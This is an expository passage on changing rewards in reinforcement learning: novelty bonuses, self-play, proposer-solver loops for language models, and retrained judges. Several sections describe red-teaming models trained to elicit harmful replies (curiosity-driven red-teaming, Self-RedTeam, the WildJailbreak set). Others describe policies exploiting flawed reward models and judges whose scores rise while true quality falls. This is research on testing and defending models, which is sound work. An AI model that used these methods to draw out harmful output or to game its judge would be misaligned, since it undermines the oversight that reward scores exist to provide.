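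For a fixed body of data, these rewards add up to the initial cost minus the final cost, so the total can't exceed the initial cost. The reward runs out when there is nothing left to learn, as any novelty bonus does in a limited world. Parker-Holder (2022), in *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, expects a similar plateau even when training uses ever harder tasks, once the agent can solve every task in the range that people specified.

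The formula also subtracts reward when predictions get worse. If it counted only improvements, a learner could earn the same reward repeatedly by forgetting a pattern and relearning it.

### The dark room

Some theories of the brain hold that organisms act to minimise surprise, the reverse of seeking prediction error. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p is the organism's model of what it will observe. Critics object that such an organism would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise it.

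Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and a creature adapted to eating and moving about doesn't expect to starve in the dark. If its model gives hunger a probability of 1 per cent, being hungry has a surprise of 4.6 and being fed has a surprise of 0.01. The creature therefore minimises surprise by leaving to find food. This answers the objection, but the expectations now act as preferences, so an organism that expected darkness and hunger would stay. Other versions of the theory add a term for the information an action is expected to provide, which gives the organism a reason to explore even when well fed.

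The dark room and the noisy television are opposite failures. Rewarding learning progress avoids both, because there is nothing more to learn from either. In language models, the closest equivalent of the dark room is the repetitive text that He and colleagues saw when they rewarded models for low entropy.

### Novelty bonuses in language models

A language model can easily produce text that is new but has no value. There are about 140 trillion ten-letter strings, almost all of them meaningless, and a model could earn a novelty reward every time by producing a different one. Training methods therefore combine novelty with a separate measure of quality.

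An early example came from red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong and colleagues trained one language model to write such prompts for another. A fixed classifier scored how harmful the replies were, and the attacking model earned an extra reward for prompts unlike those it had already written. Its prompts were more varied than those from earlier reinforcement-learning methods and at least as effective at producing harmful replies.

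Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count how often each final answer to a math problem has appeared during training and add a bonus for rare answers. Counting is practical because a model gives only a limited number of different answers to a problem, even though it can write endless solutions. With the bonus alone, models solved more of the training problems, but the gains carried over poorly to new ones. Subtracting a baseline, so that heavily repeated answers lost reward, worked better. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, accuracy rose and the loss of variety was smaller.

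They also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within the current batch. This is closer to a rarity reward because it depends on what the model produces now, and they recommend it for keeping answers varied at test time. This fits the example of the two poems, where a bonus based on past counts helps a model find alternatives but fades before it can preserve them.

*CDE* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) rewards curiosity in two ways. One bonus favours answers that the model finds improbable. The other is larger when several estimates of how well an answer is going disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar cases. Accuracy on AIME problems was about 3 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, or one problem per competition. The gain is modest, and accuracy doesn't measure how many different correct solutions the model kept.

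### Rewards that change from parent to child

Bailey studies a more thorough change, in which past experience alters what the reward measures. In a simulated ecosystem, agents called Ents eat, reproduce and die. They share one policy, which reinforcement learning updates continuously. Each Ent's reward is a weighted sum of food eaten, offspring, pain and changes in its holdings of several currencies, including coins. Coins are useless, but each Ent initially receives a reward of 0.3 for picking one up.

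An Ent inherits from its mother a weight on each kind of reward and an expectation of how much of each it should have earned by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its own totals with those expectations, and the result can change any weight its child inherits except the weight on pain. For example, if it has earned more than expected from coins, its child inherits a slightly higher weight on coins and a higher expectation. If it has earned less, both go down.

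When coins dropped into the world at a constant rate of 50 or more every ten seconds, Ents with a fixed policy spent so much time collecting them that the population always died out. In the main test, Bailey started the rate at 10 and raised it well past 50, at one of two speeds.

| Condition | Populations surviving, faster rise | Populations surviving, slower rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed policy, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
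| Continued learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Continued learning, changing rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Continued learning, changing rewards and evolving bodies | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

In the surviving populations whose bodies did not evolve, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04. Ents still picked up coins that lay nearby, but no longer neglected food or mating to get them. When picking up a coin also provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight rose to its maximum of 1. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived. None of 12 survived a stronger poison, but that test also used the faster rise in supply, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the poison's strength.

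The updating rule does not by itself favour useful behaviour. A mother who has collected unusually many coins passes on a higher weight for coins, and Bailey saw this weight rise in some family lines. The population's average fell because those lines had fewer children. The need to survive in a world with fixed physical rules corrected the trend. Without it, the rule could reinforce a harmful habit, much as majority voting reinforces a wrong answer.

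Bailey notes that the Ents would also have earned more under the fixed reward by collecting fewer coins, living longer and having more children, so the experiment doesn't prove that they could not have survived under that reward. But they did not learn this policy before the population died out. The changing reward helped them adapt in time.

### Fixed over histories

A novelty reward changes over single outputs, but the rule behind it can stay fixed over whole histories. If a model earns 1 for each output it has never produced before and 0 for each repeat, its total reward is U(h), the number of different outputs in its history h. The reward for the next output y is the increase it causes:

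r(y | h) = U(h, y) − U(h).

The history A, A, B is always worth 2, and A, B, C is always worth 3. The bonus 1/√N also gives each history a fixed total. An output that appears N times earns 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, or roughly 2√N. A hundred copies of one output earn 18.6, while fifty copies each of two outputs earn 25.5.

A reward that depends on past outputs doesn't necessarily favour variety. If a model gets a reward of 1 each time it repeats its previous output, the total reward is also a fixed function of the output history, and it is highest when the output never changes. The novelty bonus favours variety because each repeat of an output adds less reward than the one before. This makes the total concave in the number of times each output appears, and entropy favours an even spread because it is concave too.

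This distinction helps with a thought experiment that writers on AI safety have discussed since 2009. In it, beings share nearly all human values but never get bored. They find the best experience available and repeat it forever, and most of what makes human life worthwhile disappears.

If the value of a life is the sum of its experiences, each with a fixed value, the conclusion follows. If one experience is worth 10, another is worth 9, and a life has time for ten experiences, repeating the better one gives 100 and an even split gives 95. If boredom makes the second occurrence of an experience worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, repeating the better one gives 29.3 and an even split gives 43.4. The rule for valuing these lives never changes, so the argument is about a fixed goal that includes variety.

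A changing goal would not give the same result as a fixed taste for variety. A mind that cared only about chess this year and only about music next year would repeat its favourite game all this year and its favourite piece all next year. During the chess year, it would also have no reason to keep its musical instruments. A mind with a fixed taste for variety would keep them because it could foresee wanting a change.

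A capable agent will explore to avoid getting stuck with a poor method, even if boredom has no special place in its goal. A mining robot, for example, would look for better seams without being rewarded for novelty. But this exploration is not always a substitute for boredom, because it lasts only while the agent expects to find something better. Once the agent has good reason to think it has found the best method, further searching is no longer worthwhile, so it repeats that method. It will probably reach that point in a stable world, though it may never do so in one that keeps changing.

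The thought experiment also depends on what counts as a repeat. Beings who counted a scene as new whenever one pixel changed colour could replay the same scene almost indefinitely without getting bored, just as robots in the open maze could be rewarded for novelty by stopping at slightly different points in empty space. The definition of a repeat can also be too broad. People don't tire of breathing, and a model that has answered a sum correctly a thousand times should not get more reward for a different answer.

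## Opponents, task-setters and judges that learn

A novelty reward changes because of what the learner has already done. In self-play, the reward for a move also depends on an opponent that improves along with the learner.

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After the game, training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimates of the winner towards the actual result. The adjusted network then plays both sides of the next games. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits self-play alone with making one design stronger than the rival programs in all three games.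 AlphaZero won at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for its rival Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

AlphaZero learned from no human games, but its loop is still open in the sense used here because the rule for winning stays fixed and comes from outside the system.

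### Why an equal opponent helps, and when it doesn't

A learner gains little from playing a fixed opponent that is much stronger or weaker than it is, because nearly every game has the same result. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, leaving out draws, a player rated d points above an opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. A learner therefore wins 1 per cent of games when it is rated 800 points below the opponent, half when they are equal, and 99 per cent when it is 800 points above. If p is the learner's probability of winning, the variance of a win-or-lose reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at equal strength and about 0.01 at either extreme. When the learner plays a copy of itself, p stays at one half however strong it becomes.

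But a learner scores one half against a copy of itself whether or not it is improving. Whether it improves depends partly on the game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if, whenever one strategy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play produces stronger and stronger players when a game is approximately transitive, but can cycle through strategies without improving when it isn't.

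Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Suppose each new version of the learner is the best reply to the previous one. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who measured progress only against the previous version would see a perfect record forever, even though the learner keeps returning to where it started. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) explains that in a fully cyclic game, any gain against one opponent comes with a loss against others.

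The learner can instead reply to the average of all past moves. If it starts with one rock and changes moves whenever two replies are equally good, it plays paper twice, then scissors, rock and paper three times each, and repeats those runs of three. After 105 rounds it has played 34 rocks, 35 papers and 36 scissors. Against a player who chose moves at random in these proportions, an opponent who knew the proportions could win only about 0.01 points per game on average. An opponent who knew the learner's next move would still win every game. As in the games between a learner and a reward-setter, the guarantee applies to the average policy, not the latest one.

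Developers often keep a population of past or deliberately different opponents. Balduzzi's team built one that favours players that are both effective and different from each other, and it consistently outperformed the alternatives in two highly cyclic resource-allocation games.

*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much damage a learning opponent can do. The experiments used Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, and restricted one player's choices. Before the restriction, that player lost an average of about 0.05 per hand. Afterwards, using Q-learning, a standard learning method, it lost 0.23 against a fixed opponent with an ideal strategy but 0.93 against an opponent that was also learning. Training against a population of five policies reduced the loss to 0.42. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which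 averages its strategy over all past rounds, lost only 0.22 in self-play. The restriction therefore accounts for a small part of the Q-learner's loss, and most of it comes from how the two players learned together. Since one player's loss in poker is the other's gain, one learner was exploiting the other rather than both getting worse.

### Attackers and defenders

A learner can overfit to a fixed opponent. In safety training, a developer may collect prompts that make a language model misbehave and then train the model to refuse them. The model becomes good at refusing those prompts, but attackers invent others. In 2025, Liu, Jiang and colleagues proposed Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model alternates between writing attacks and answering them, and a separate reward model determines which side succeeded.

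The attacker and defender each did better when they learned together than when they trained against a fixed opponent. The attacks were about 22 per cent more varied, measured by similarity in meaning, and the defender scored about 66 per cent higher on WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get round a model's safety training.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Learners may never reach that equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Safety here is also defined by the reward model's scores, so an unsafe answer that is wrongly scored as safe would still count as safe.

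A learning opponent isn't always better than a fixed one. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes debates in which one language model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges. Optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as self-play. The optimisation consisted of choosing the best of several outputs, without retraining either model, so the proposer had much less opportunity to overfit to the critic than in a long training run.

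### Models that write their own problems

Most work on language models has no opponent to beat. A developer can still imitate the rising difficulty of self-play by training one model to write problems that are hard for another. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same model, a proposer and a solver, and repeat four steps:

1. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If a share s of the answers agree with the most common one, the proposer earns 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty if many questions in the same batch have similar wording.
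2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions.
3. The developer keeps the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these questions with a majority-vote reward.

A question earns the proposer 1 if five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and nothing if all ten agree. Huang and colleagues justify aiming at one half by citing a lower bound on the KL divergence between the solver and the best policy for the question. The bound is proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half and is the same variance that makes an equal opponent useful in chess.

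The comparison with chess is weak because the rules of chess determine who wins, whereas a solver that agrees with itself half the time may be wrong every time. The bound measures how far training could move the solver, and it is just as large when the majority answer is wrong.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base over four rounds. Scores are averages over seven maths benchmarks, and the label columns give the share of majority answers that a stronger model judged correct. In the right-hand columns, one model played both roles.

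| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The pair improved for three rounds and the single model for only one. Smaller models peaked sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, declined after its first round. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because the smallest model began to decline when 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the largest was still improving at 49 per cent. This doesn't rule out wrong labels, because earlier experiments with deliberately wrong labels showed that models differ in how many they can tolerate.

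Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the same loop for ten rounds. The score again peaked in round three, at 49.10, but fell to 34.60 by round ten, nearly 12 points below the 46.17 they measured for the untrained model. By then, the majority answer was correct only 2 per cent of the time, even when the question made sense. The size of the early gain is less certain, because Huang and colleagues had measured the untrained model at 42.58. Their figures give an improvement of 6.5 points at the peak, and the later ones give 2.9.

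### Unanswerable questions and repeated ones

A solver may give different answers to the same question because the question is difficult or because it makes no sense, and the proposer gets the same reward in both cases. For instance, if a question leaves out a condition, half the answers may assume one thing and half another, and the proposer gets the maximum reward.

Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check a sample of 200 questions from each round and found that the share of valid ones fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. The filter that keeps questions with intermediate agreement raised the share of invalid ones. Only 28 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

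To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, they trained the solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them for the second. The solver's final score was 49.91 after training on the repaired set and 46.54 after training on the original, which was hardly better than no training. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model, so its repairs may have improved the questions in other ways too.

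The proposer also repeated itself. Three types of question made up 59.5 per cent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty for repetition missed this because it compares wording, so questions of the most common type fell into 22 separate clusters, each small enough to attract only a light penalty. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, note that the penalty also applies only within a batch. The proposer can move to a different kind of question in the next round and return to the old kind later, without any single batch looking repetitive. This resembles the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, and their remedy also takes the past into account, by penalising similarity to questions from earlier rounds.

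*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) argues that the proposer drifts towards problems that the solver has already learned, even when the wording varies. It therefore trains a small detector to distinguish questions that the solver has trained on from questions held back from training. The detector represents each question by the average of the solver's last-layer activations over the question's tokens. It learns a single central point for familiar questions, and the proposer earns less for a question close to that point. This novelty reward has a weight of 0.3. The system generates 20,000 candidate questions per round, twice the usual number in these experiments, partly so that it has questions to hold back.

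The lay summary of *OCNR* reports that models keep improving over many more rounds, but Li, Huang and colleagues got small gains when they rebuilt the method from its description. The table gives the best average score on the seven maths benchmarks within five rounds. It includes that team's own method, R-Quest, which adds a check for invalid questions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
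| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

These are best scores, so they don't test OCNR's main claim, which is about what happens after scores peak. They also come from the developers of a competing method. Still, half a point more on one model and slightly less on the other suggests that a lack of novelty was not the main problem in the first five rounds.

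R-Quest supports the same conclusion. It discourages repetition by comparing each question with eight others from the batch and withholding the reward if any of them is the same type of exercise. If 10 per cent of the batch is of its type, a question passes with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. At 30 per cent, the chance falls to 6 per cent. Over ten rounds, the version without the validity check still collapsed late in training, while the version without the repetition rule declined slightly but stayed above the untrained model. The full method reached its highest score, 51.92, in round ten. Doubling the number of comparisons to sixteen made the questions more varied but the solver worse, perhaps because the rule also rejected harder versions of familiar exercises.

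### Answers from programs and documents

A proposer and solver can also get the correct answers from outside the model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. For example, the model might write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, which turns the input 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The solver might have to predict that output from the program and the input, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several such examples. As with other checking programs, the solver's votes don't affect the verdict.

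Running the code also rejects tasks that make no sense, since a program that crashes produces no answer to learn from, but it doesn't show whether a task is worth learning. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tracked rewards over nine rounds of this kind of training and estimated how much learnable structure the data contained. Both the proposer's and the solver's rewards gradually rose, but the estimate didn't rise with them. At times reward also moved back and forth between the two roles. In a system that sets its own problems, a rising reward may mean only that the proposer has found problems that suit its scoring rule.

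SPICE, which Liu, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses documents instead of programs. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Documents cover subjects that no program can check, such as history or law, and each new passage gives the proposer something different to ask about. But the check is looser, because the passage may be wrong, the proposer may misread it, or the question may be ambiguous to anyone who hasn't read it. Running code checks an answer exactly but adds no facts about the world beyond what the programs compute.

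*Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares checking tasks with checking answers. A strict filter on which tasks entered the training data prevented collapse under every reward tested, and none of the rewards prevented it without the filter. This agrees with the R-Quest results, but R-Zero's filter favoured invalid questions. A filter has to test whether a question is sound, which agreement between answers doesn't show.

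The same work also tests a checker that makes errors. Rad and colleagues had found that, with a fixed set of problems, such errors only slow learning as long as the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. In self-play, training collapsed even while that condition held. At a noise level of 0.4, performance failed on the kind of task the model was training on, and at 0.7 the average across all tests failed too. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which a wrong verdict affects both what the solver learns and which tasks the proposer writes next, and those tasks can in turn produce further wrong verdicts.

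### Judges that are retrained

A developer who uses a reward model can retrain it between rounds of RLHF on new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Retraining can correct the flawed reward model in the earlier example, where a useless answer made up one in 10,000 outputs before training and 82 per cent after training at β = 0.1. A thousand comparisons of the original model's answers contain 2,000 answers, and there is only an 18 per cent chance that any of them exploits the flaw. After training, nearly every comparison includes one that does. People mark it down, and the new reward model learns to score it 0.

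Other flaws remain. Suppose another useless answer appears once in a million times and also scores 2. If the developer retrains the original model at β = 0.1, this answer takes about 4 per cent of the output at the optimum and good answers take nearly all the rest, which is a large improvement. But weakening the penalty further brings the problem back. The original flaw takes half the output when β is about 0.117, and the rarer one does so at about 0.076. Retraining allows more optimisation before the damage begins, but in each further round the developer has to find a flaw that was too rare to matter in the round before.

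The policy that the next round starts from also matters. In the same example, training at β = 0.05 left only 0.001 per cent of the policy's answers good. A developer who continued from that policy and sampled eight answers per prompt would see a good one about once in 12,500 prompts, so even a perfect reward model would have almost nothing to reinforce. New comparisons also can't correct people's own mistakes. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough to win comparisons, the retrained reward model will still score it highly.

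Some systems train the judge within the loop, without new human comparisons. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, trains a judge alongside a proposer and a solver. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that the parts of such a system can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines.

In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) built a model of this problem small enough to measure exactly. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which makes 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a true quality hidden from the judge, a small network that starts out partly accurate. In the basic version, the judge is updated on the policy's outputs after every policy update. True quality rose once and then stopped rising, while the judge's scores kept going up. By the third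 round, the policy nearly always produced the same output. The table shows the final results for several versions. Agreement is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 means that both rank the outputs in the same order.

| Judge | True quality | Agreement with true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
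| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with occasional true scores | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continually corrected with true scores | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge kept it more accurate but hardly improved the policy, so in this setting neither a fixed judge nor a freely changing one was enough. Updating the judge slowly did better, which Sarr attributes to the policy keeping its variety for longer. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the basic version had only five runs, and one bad run lowered its average. Averaging several judges brought the result to 1.75 just by avoiding the bad run, without improving the others. About half of the apparent gain from slow updates could therefore come from avoiding a bad run. The table also shows the best of several settings for most methods. These problems are less likely to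 explain the gain from continual correction, but that method relied on the true scores, which a developer normally doesn't have.

R-Quest offers some evidence from a language model. Its solver also judges whether questions are valid, so the judge changes as the solver learns. Freezing the judge lowered the best maths score from 51.64 to 49.93. However, the changing judge was anchored by examples from a set of 1,943 training questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled in advance, which made up 10 per cent of the solver's training data in every round. The judge was much less reliable at the start, but by round ten it caught 86 per cent of invalid questions in a held-out set. Its overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones, which is tolerable when the proposer can write thousands more.

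People who use a system can also change with it. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, analyses a simplified model in which users adapt how they write requests and the developer retrains the AI on what they do. Even though the users and the AI have the same objective, they can settle on a poor arrangement because neither tries enough alternatives. This can happen in every version of the problem, and in some versions the outcome is worse than before any retraining.

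### What a moving target does to a network

So far the damage has come from what the changing reward favours. A changing target can also make a network worse at learning, whatever the target is. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) show this with the CIFAR-10 images in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*. They trained one network on the correct labels throughout and another on labels they shuffled every 20 epochs (passes through the training images).

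The error fell smoothly when the labels were fixed, but went up and down when they were shuffled. The network trained on shuffled labels also deteriorated. More of its units became dormant, staying almost inactive whatever the image, and the effective rank of its features fell. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the features vary in. If 500 features always rise and fall together, they carry no more information than one, so their effective rank is 1.

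In the paper's notation, the shuffle renames whole classes, so all the pictures of ships might be relabelled "dogs", and images that shared a label still share one. The network's features got worse even though, in principle, it could have kept everything it had learned about telling the classes apart and relearned only their names.

The experiment models a problem in actor–critic methods, reinforcement-learning methods in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. The critic's targets depend partly on its own predictions and on what the policy currently does, so they change during training even if the reward never does. GRPO, which many of the language-model experiments used, has no critic and so avoids this problem.

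Obando-Ceron and colleagues reduced the damage while the labels kept changing. They divided the network's features into groups and forced the activations in each group to sum to 1, so they could never all be zero. The damage from a changing target thus depends partly on how the network is built. The experiment was small, with three runs of each version, and the task wasn't reinforcement learning.

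The shuffle is arbitrary, so nothing the network learned under the old labels helps it predict the new ones. By contrast, a learner that has stopped leaving its queen undefended against a weak chess opponent still needs that habit when the opponent improves. Rock-paper-scissors is closer to the shuffled labels, because when the opponent switches from rock to scissors, paper changes from the winning move to the losing one.
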